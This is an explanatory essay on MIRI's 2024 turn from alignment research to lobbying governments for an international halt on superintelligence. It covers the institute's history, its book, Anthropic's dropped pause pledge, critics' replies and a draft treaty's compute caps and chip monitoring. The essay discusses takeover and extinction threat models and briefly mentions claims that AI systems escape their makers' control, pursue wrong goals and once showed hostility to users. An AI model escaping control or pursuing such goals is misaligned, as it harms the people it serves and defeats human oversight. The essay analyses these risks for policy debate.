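# MIRI's turn from AI companies to governments

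## What MIRI is and what it changed in 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It campaigns for governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, because its leaders expect such a system to cause human extinction. For most of MIRI's history, its staff worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and hoped to solve it before anyone built a machine smarter than people. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

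A few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable current general AI systems. These systems, and the work of making more capable ones, are called frontier AI, and the firms are called AI companies or labs. MIRI had mostly spoken to people who might do technical work on alignment, not to the companies themselves, so its change of course may be less of a turn away from these companies than it looks.

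### From speeding up AI to aligning it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, writes in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky then looked into the question and decided he had been completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute had moved to alignment, which Yudkowsky called "the Friendly AI problem".

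From 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities. According to its timeline, Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI led to the discussion site LessWrong, and the institute co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to Agent Foundations, its name for research on basic mathematical problems that bear on alignment. It ran workshops for researchers from other fields and paid for groups around the world to hold their own.

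In 2017, when its leaders had become more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, MIRI added an engineering-heavy programme, most of which it kept unpublished. Nate Soares, then its executive director, described the part he was most excited about as a search for new foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations were not to depend on gradient descent, the method AI companies use to train neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers step by step to reduce errors. So even MIRI's most practical programme was an attempt to find a different way of building AI from the one the companies used.

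In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main focus. He could not tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the work. The same update listed possible plans, all for research and none involving governments: housing a wider range of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying the old ideas forward in another form.

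For the next two years, MIRI supported research on a smaller scale, debated with other alignment researchers, and wrote up its view of the situation. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

### The update of January 2024

MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024, but Bourgon dated the change to 2023. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. The size of a run is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October Bourgon moved from chief operating officer to chief executive, and Soares from chief executive to president. Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter the following spring, also reported that MIRI had hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba to manage communications, both senior roles.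 In December Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk as one of sixteen people the senators invited.

Bourgon set out three objectives. The policy objective was to raise the probability that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In such an international halt, states agree to stop this work everywhere, with verification and enforcement, whereas in a unilateral pause one company or country stops without waiting for the rest. Bourgon wanted the halt to last until people understand these systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands, and wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

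Under communications, MIRI would explain its view to a broad audience. Bourgon saw this as a way to support the policy work and to bring neglected ideas into the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose publicly without being dismissed as extreme. Under research, MIRI would keep a portfolio that included alignment, but it had become more doubtful that alignment research could produce useful results unless policy gave the field more time. According to a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares went further, believing that humans should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of cognitive ability and should first find ways to enhance it.

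Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would "likely" rank above research in MIRI's new priorities. His reasons were fading hope in alignment research and a public more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. Not all staff agreed, and Thiergart used the footnotes to dissent in favour of research. MIRI's legal status as a charity limits the policy programmes it can run, so Bourgon said it would work closely with organisations freer to engage in advocacy.

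Bourgon described MIRI's past work as alignment research and outreach to technical audiences, "the sort of people who might do relevant technical work". He now wanted to reach policymakers and the groups that influence them, in which he included AI researchers. He did not announce a break with AI companies, and neither did Duleba in the communications strategy that followed.

Both documents also contain a smaller request than the worldwide halt MIRI wanted. Bourgon thought that if governments lacked the will for a moratorium, the best policy aim was an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field, in place before anyone decides to use them. Duleba asked companies as well as governments to plan ahead and to set up international controls on computing power sufficient to halt any dangerous AI development, along with working procedures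 for using them. A company could agree to help with that and keep training models in the meantime.

### The communications strategy of May 2024

Duleba published MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* on 29 May 2024. She stated the objective more bluntly than Bourgon had, writing that it was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it is too late. She wrote that MIRI wanted to shatter the Overton window rather than shift it, and rejected advice to speak more diplomatically.

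Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Since some of them cannot judge the technical claims, she also wanted to reach the people they turn to for advice, particularly those with experience in national security. She did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think MIRI needed to. She wanted to reach the general public because elected officials want to please their constituents. Most of the material for these audiences would be introductory. She also wanted to keep serving deeply technical readers, partly because they were MIRI's most committed advocates and partly because she thought only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

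She divided the material into "rock" and "wave". Rock content, such as a website or a book, stays useful for several years. Wave content follows the news and appears mostly in interviews and on social media. Someone might first hear of the danger on a talk show, look MIRI up and read a book, then subscribe to a newsletter and see regular reminders. MIRI was short of material at nearly every point in this cycle, and Duleba proposed starting with rock content. MIRI was considering a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

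Duleba also specified what her team would not do. It would not invest in protests or other grass-roots advocacy, though some staff took part in protests as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, because other groups were doing that and she thought the capabilities that worried MIRI most could not be demonstrated until it was too late. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

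### Staff, money and output since then

The communications team began 2024 with two people and hired three more by the end of April. Howe, one of those hires, writes candidly about the year in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. The staff agreed on the need for a global halt but disagreed about how audiences think, and Duleba came to see that disagreement as a major obstacle to finishing anything. The new website missed its 2024 launch dates. Some of the team were disappointed with their public output, and at the end of the year Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky.

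In 2024 MIRI also started a Technical Governance Team, which works on how a halt could function in practice. It began with Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of that year. The team took part in the working groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for AI models. In 2025 it published a research agenda built around the off switch and helped write a draft treaty, which it then developed into a fuller draft international agreement. Brewer and Barnett (2025), in *Announcing*, advertised an eight-week research fellowship for early 2026, with a stipend of $1,200 a week. In November 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. But the team has directed most of its effort at the US federal government.

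MIRI's budgets reflect the shift. It projected spending $5.6 million in 2024, and in the appeal for its first fundraiser in six years, it put the 2025 figure at about $7.1 million (MIRI, 2025). For 2026 it budgeted around $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research budget covers most of its governance work, and MIRI describes the technical alignment research it still supports as "a small amount". By then the communications team had about seven full-time staff, counting Yudkowsky and Soares, and MIRI advertised for two to eight more.

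Donors were slower to support the new direction. MIRI's reserves were $16 million at the end of 2024, and it expected them to fall to $10 million by the end of 2025. To restore two years' worth of reserves, it set a target of $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from a matching grant. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, which secured the whole match and brought the total to about $3.4 million. MIRI had said it did not know how many of the people who used to fund its alignment research would pay for policy and communications. This result suggests that many did not, or have not yet.

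In the same appeal, MIRI said one of the jobs it wanted to fill was maintaining relationships with "colleagues and allies", including safety teams at the labs. Nearly two years after the change of strategy, MIRI still regarded some of the companies' employees as people to work with.

### The book and the public campaign

The short book became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which Little, Brown and Company published on 16 September 2025. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares said it was about 60,000 words long and written for a broad audience. It opened at number seven on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction, and at number eight for hardcover nonfiction. MIRI's account of the launch includes the rank but not the number of copies sold, so the book's total readership is hard to estimate. The book cost MIRI far more to produce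 and promote than it brought in.

The book's reach beyond its readers is easier to see. Interviews with its authors drew millions of views, and it was endorsed by people as different as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it a must-read, while others dismissed it. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but that report is second-hand and comes from an interested party. In one public instance, Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in the chambers of Congress in January 2026, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled on its first anniversary.

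MIRI has not kept entirely to Duleba's list of things to avoid. Yudkowsky reached more people than ever through the book tour, although Soares shared the work. In 2024 MIRI left protests to other groups, but by August 2026 it was asking visitors to its website to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others made the same pledge.

In November 2026 MIRI went further towards mass advertising with a campaign called *Do not accept*. The campaign's website imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. The terms that visitors have supposedly accepted are that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control, that nobody understands how the systems work, that the companies keep breaking their safety commitments and that the result will very likely kill everyone. Each term comes with news reports and other sources. A short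 film accompanies the list, and at the end visitors can add their names to the message "we do not accept these terms". Unlike most of MIRI's recent work, the message is addressed to the AI companies.

MIRI made the campaign with a partner called Don't Panic and planned to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. rcc objected that the film never defines superintelligence and stirs up feeling about human extinction without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Other users replied that many people respond better when an emotional appeal comes before the arguments, and that any advertising was better than none. Everyone in the discussion already knew the arguments, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a cinema audience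 will respond to the film.

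## Why MIRI turned to governments

MIRI's case for turning to governments is spread across several documents. The January 2024 update argues that alignment research will come too late, and that the public and officials had become more willing to listen. The May 2024 communications strategy adds that only a blunt message will produce strong enough law. Yudkowsky had already argued in *TIME* in March 2023 that a halt must be worldwide, or the work would move elsewhere. MIRI's staff also argue that companies don't keep to their plans and pledges under competitive pressure, but neither 2024 document gives this as a reason, and the best evidence for it dates from 2026.

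### Too little time for alignment research

MIRI's leaders lost hope in alignment research before they began to place hope in governments. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his claim that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard".

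Bourgon gave the reasons in MIRI's January 2024 update. He thought humanity understood far too little about how to align smarter-than-human systems. Researchers, including MIRI's own, had made little progress, and most of the field either worked on questions other than the core difficulties or assumed those difficulties away. Time also looked short. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, were better than some of MIRI's staff had expected, so those staff found it more plausible that companies could build a world-destroying system with few or no new algorithmic ideas. In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across cognitive tasks. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

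MIRI's *The Problem* (December 2024) explains why MIRI expects failure to be fatal. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In three days, for example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and with present methods they will very likely be the wrong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a world full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to satisfy such goals, so people would not survive. *The Problem* predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Because the prediction depends on that condition, a halt could help by giving people time to find better methods.

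One reader of the January update doubted that the field's record proved much. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. A field can look hopeless merely because it has the wrong concepts. Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they would not give up the idea of absolute rest, and then special relativity arrived quickly. This is a good reason to fund researchers with unusual ideas, but a weaker reason to expect a breakthrough within the nine years that MIRI's researchers thought they had.

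### Why one company's stop is not enough

In *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for a moratorium with no exception for governments or militaries, and for immediate agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad. The same reasoning applies to companies. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, another firm would create the same danger. Duleba wrote in MIRI's May 2024 strategy that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown would prevent disaster, though she did not discuss what would happen if a single company stopped.

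Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since made that case more explicitly than MIRI did. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concludes that it should keep developing AI and argue for industry-wide rules, while MIRI concludes that governments should stop all developers together. Both see the same problem with a unilateral pause, but they disagree about how dangerous it is to continue in the meantime.

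### The companies' plans and pledges

As late as 2022, MIRI's leaders were still asking AI companies to publish their alignment plans. OpenAI had published a description of its approach, which relied on using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for stating it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, wrote up the challenge. He explained that a written plan forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot inconsistencies and notice when new information undermines them. The companies could leave sensitive details vague. MIRI also hoped they would compete to have the sanest plan.

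Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. MIRI had not shown either company a draft or asked for its side first. One commenter objected to this and said they would be very surprised if the companies had done so little strategic thinking. Bensinger replied that routinely clearing criticism in advance would stifle it, and he offered to publicise any answer that proved MIRI wrong. The request is therefore poor evidence about what plans the companies had, though it does show what MIRI wanted from them in 2022.

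Anthropic's pledge to pause is a better test. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts AI systems into safety levels and requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous ones. The company wrote that the policy "implicitly" required it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's call for such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

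Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides the behaviour of competitors:

- Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. That made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
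- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the policy's higher requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that the strongest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible".

Anthropic said that defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily would have defeated the policy's purpose. Instead, it moved the most demanding measures to a list of recommendations for the industry and promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk.

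Holden Karnofsky led the revision after pushing for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies and that he does not want responsible developers to slow down when others won't. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach levels at which the old policy seemed to require protecting them from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also expected that a pause without clear evidence of danger would look like crying wolf. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself.

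Williams and Freund, researchers at the governance institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had always had an exception. A clause let the company relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency" created by a reckless competitor. The second version of the policy widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The two had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still count the change as a loss, since a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

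MIRI's people were harsher. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he had never believed in the policy at all and asking others to notice that he had been right to call it empty. One reader was willing to do so but asked where he had said this in advance. In comments the same year, Bensinger accused Anthropic of lying to the public about whether the policy was binding. The escape clause weakens that charge, but Anthropic's own description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy supports it.

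The episode supports a limited form of MIRI's premise. The policy did change what Anthropic did, as long as the changes didn't risk making it fall behind competitors. Karnofsky believes the company would not otherwise have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and Williams and Freund found that the revision lowered none of the existing safeguards. But Anthropic gave up the part of the policy that carried that risk before any situation required a pause.

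### A more receptive public

MIRI wanted a new plan because it was losing hope in alignment research. It chose to pursue an international halt because the public's response in 2023 made it more hopeful about one. Until recently, Bourgon wrote, MIRI had put much more hope in some technical route to stopping the spread of dangerous AI, because the difficulties of a halt are so obvious.

Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. In it he described people outside the industry who, on first hearing of the danger, suggested that maybe nobody should build such a thing. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and public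 figures in signing a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the Senate forum Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom while other senators took notes. Bourgon would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

All of this suggests that people would listen, but not that they would legislate. Bourgon partly allowed for this. He thought that even if policymakers did not act at once, MIRI could lay groundwork for them to build on after a serious but survivable AI disaster. In May 2024 Duleba saw no sign that sweeping legislation was close, and in February 2026 Anthropic judged that discussions of safety had yet to gain real traction in the US federal government. Anthropic had a motive to reach that judgement, since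 it helps to excuse the dropped pledge, but Duleba did not.

### The case for bluntness

Duleba's communications strategy explains how MIRI hoped to turn attention into law. Policymakers work by compromise, and she feared that compromise would weaken any serious bill until it did nothing. She thought policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they truly understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same argument in *TIME*.

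The people who advised her to be more diplomatic wanted MIRI to build credibility and not lose it by sounding weird. She gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so nobody was making the case candidly. Second, audiences were tired of politics as usual and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, and most importantly, MIRI was asking for so much that a softened message would not give people enough reason to agree. She accepted that some people would take MIRI less seriously or stop inviting it, and that it was probably making some mistakes.

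Her reasons partly conflict. If MIRI is filling a gap, blunt and diplomatic groups can divide the work and may even help each other. But if softened messages cannot succeed, the diplomatic groups are wasting their time or doing harm. MIRI's staff have tended towards the second view, which has caused much of the friction with their allies.

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander complained that while the rest of the field pursued a sensible portfolio of strategies, MIRI and a few other supporters of a pause tried to sabotage every strategy except their own. Bensinger asked how a critical post could sabotage anyone. He doubted that a researcher at Anthropic would stop working because MIRI declined to call the company the good guys. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had criticised MIRI's views in an essay, and nobody called that a betrayal of the common effort. Bensinger also denied that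 he wanted the company to profess MIRI's beliefs. He objected that it put too little emphasis on the danger. Amodei had once put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but only when asked on stage, and the front page of Anthropic's website carried no such warning.

Bensinger is right that a company can hope to solve alignment and still warn people much more loudly than Anthropic does. But he conceded that the post that started the argument was sloppy and sounded harsher than he meant. When someone is blunt, the audience may argue about the wording and miss a reasonable point. Duleba's strategy does not account for that risk.

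### A choice between unlikely plans

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts of this kind seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Because MIRI already thinks governments probably won't agree to a halt, a critic who says they never will would also need to name a plan with better odds to refute its argument.

The update announcing MIRI's new strategy also included a dissent by Thiergart, who argued that MIRI should keep trying to persuade the companies. She expected more from influencing decision makers at the labs, and from building a scientific consensus on the risks, than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She wanted MIRI to make technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, to companies, regulators and governments' scientific advisers.

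### Overconfidence and its costs to others

The comparison depends heavily on MIRI's confidence that alignment research will fail. Wei Dai, who has debated AI risk with MIRI since at least 2011, thought by 2024 that this confidence was probably excessive. In the earlier debates, he had found MIRI too sure that it could solve alignment quickly. He put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about half, with about the same chance of doom even if alignment succeeded, and considered this more than enough to justify a pause. But he warned that if MIRI campaigned on a claim that proved wrong, the mistake could discredit everyone who wanted a pause.

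Wei Dai also worried that if alignment seemed to make progress, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. This could happen even if the progress was an illusion, because most people could not tell the difference. Another commenter answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it turns out to be wrong, people ought to trust it less and trust those who were right more. Bensinger agreed, and added that MIRI does not rely on a single claim. Policymakers can check for themselves that alignment is unsolved, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that many leaders of the field see a serious chance of failure. They can hardly check whether a solution is generations away, but MIRI did not need to rest its case on that. He admitted, though, that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected researchers to succeed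 in time.

Bensinger's answer addresses the risk to MIRI's own reputation better than the risk to others, who would also be discredited even though they hadn't made the claim. It also describes a more cautious campaign than the one MIRI later ran; in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares put their strongest claim in the title of their book.

A reader of MIRI's communications strategy objected that MIRI's theory makes almost no new predictions about what people will see before the catastrophe, so nobody can test it in time. Yudkowsky has said that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them, and others in the discussion compared this to forecasting the climate of 2100 without knowing next month's weather. Another commenter pointed out that a climate model that covers 2100 also yields forecasts for 2040 and 2070. MIRI would persuade more sceptics if it offered some intermediate forecasts.

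### Reviews of the book

Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepted that the danger was serious but had reservations about the book's certainty or its writing. In *Book Review* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said he would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agreed. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a needed wake-up call but a chore to read. Scott Alexander recommended it to general readers, although he was much less certain of its main claim.

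Clara Collier thought that approach too generous. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she shares the worry about superintelligence but argues that the details of the scenario determine which policy makes sense. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. This follows if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, so that nothing learned from earlier systems carries over. If AI improves continuously, even quickly, researchers can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one attempt. Collier found that Yudkowsky and Soares give the sudden leap two sentences in their book's introduction and never defend it. She also noted that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that open hostility like that of an early Microsoft chatbot had become extremely rare. Wei Dai had feared that critics would cite apparent progress against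 MIRI in roughly this way, although Collier agreed that the techniques behind the progress might not work on much more capable systems.

Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not depend on a sudden leap. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a critical response to her review, Collier admitted that she had described the idea in too extreme a form, but maintained that the book's scenario still requires a radical break between the first AI of general human ability and earlier systems. MIRI's defenders say that the book treats present research as insufficient rather than irrelevant. That claim is more careful, but less certain than the book's title.

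The philosopher William MacAskill called the proposed halt extremely unlikely and possibly harmful in his original review, which a commenter quotes under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a post by Bensinger. He argued that if the halt stopped only the leaders, others would catch up, and the race might resume with more competitors. He also thought the proposal distracted from more practical work. Replying to Bensinger, he put the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1% and 40% and favoured doing many things that each help a little, including measures to slow AI down at the most dangerous stage. He asked how anyone could be so sure that all such work would fall short.

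MacAskill also described a conversation with a potential donor who took the risk of takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor equated AI safety with stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear the idea again. MacAskill guessed that the *TIME* article was largely to blame. This is only one case, but it is the kind of damage to others that Wei Dai had warned of.

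One commenter asked MacAskill how his small measures would add up to several decades of delay, or to an AI that does not kill everyone. Bensinger admitted that he had misread some of MacAskill's views, and now thought they agreed on most of what mattered: the situation is crazy, the labs are irresponsible, and governments should be able to slow AI down. He thought it mattered much less whether the risk was 20%, 50% or higher. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the book could have centred on those weaker claims, but instead centred on a much stronger one without justifying it.

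Suppose, for illustration, that MIRI's campaign has a 5% chance of securing a halt, and that a halt would remove all the danger. The campaign then removes a twentieth of the risk, whether the risk is 90% or 10%. MacAskill's approach is better only if his many small measures together remove more than that. The more important disagreement is therefore about how well the smaller measures work, which a very high estimate of the risk does not settle. The estimate matters more for deciding how long a delay to accept. A halt would delay any benefits from AI, and someone who puts the risk at a few per cent could reasonably refuse a delay of decades that MIRI would gladly accept.

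## The international halt MIRI proposes, and whether governments would agree

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence, and to put all but small collections of AI chips under international supervision. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters admit that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. They also advise governments not to begin with an off switch, which was MIRI's fallback in 2024, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

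In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains fifteen articles, with notes on their purpose and on earlier treaties with similar provisions. The team calls its numbers best guesses and expects negotiators to revise them. It wants to stop AI development before any system can automate AI research, because such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

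### Two governments in charge

The two drafts differ most over who decides. In the book's version, every member state has a vote in an International Superintelligence Agency, and a council of fifteen takes most decisions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and the other ten are elected. In the team's version, the council starts with only the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes new limits, and either government can veto its decisions. Other states can join the agreement but can only recommend amendments.

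Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because the United States and China lead AI development and no halt can work without them. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The team therefore wants every other state to join, and expects the two powers to persuade them with access to AI chips or, where that fails, pressure them with sanctions. This fits the present balance of power, but every other government would have to accept limits that the United States and China could change without its agreement.

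### The caps on training

The main limits apply to training compute:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Anyone may train without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers must submit their code and data in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| More than 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Companies had already exceeded the cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, developers had by 2025 trained about thirty models using more than ten times the cap. People could keep using existing models.

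The team would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the agreement limits compute, which inspectors can measure. The caps also determine which chips need monitoring. The agreement exempts any cluster with no more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The book had described eight as clearly safe.

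How long would the largest exempt cluster need to reach the cap? An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that suits fast training. Scher and colleagues assume that developers get half of that in practice, which they call realistic but optimistic. The cluster's speed is then:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that speed, reaching 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, would take 7.3 days, and reaching 10²⁴ would take two years. The team considers a two-year run "somewhat impractical", as the limit is meant to ensure.

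By the same calculation, the sixteen chips would need only 73 days to exceed the cap on further training of an existing model, and nobody would be monitoring them. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the main cap in twelve days. Reaching that cap would not be dangerous in itself, because the team set it below the level at which it expects danger from current methods.

Better methods could remove that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, work that now takes the exempt cluster two years would take it 81 days after two years of progress and nine days after four. Single inventions can also bring sudden gains, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The team therefore admits that the caps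 would fail unless governments also restricted research.

### Finding and watching the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster above the limit on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but small owners might have to move their chips and use them remotely. States would update their registers every 90 days and ask permission for each transfer.

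New chips are easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. China is building a supply chain of its own, but inspectors could watch that too if China took part.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the existing stock of chips would be hard to find. Data centres with 100,000 chips are too large and use too much power to hide, and intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. They still set the limit at sixteen chips, partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

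Inspectors would then have to tell whether chips are training a new model or running a finished one. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slower cables could prevent training while leaving existing services running. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the work that operators declare. If they still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

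The agreement lets people run existing models because it was not obvious in August 2025 that those models could do much of the work of creating superintelligence. The team warns that once models can automate much of AI research, governments will also have to control how people use them, which requires more intrusive inspection. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), describes the "rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026". Coding agents are AI systems that write software with little supervision. A government adopting the draft at the end of 2026 would need to check the team's assumption again before relying on it.

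### Limits on research

The agreement would restrict research into better ways of training general AI systems, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. For the most dangerous topics, states would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the work. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them.

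Critics doubt that governments can police ideas. The team replies that few people can do this research. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview them, follow where they work next and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Most researchers also want legal, well-paid jobs, so a ban would deter many of them without much enforcement.

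This reply works better against large companies than against small groups. The team concedes that a project on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The closest precedent for a ban on publishing AI research is a 1946 US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. US courts have never settled whether that law violates freedom of speech, and such a ban would probably raise the same question.

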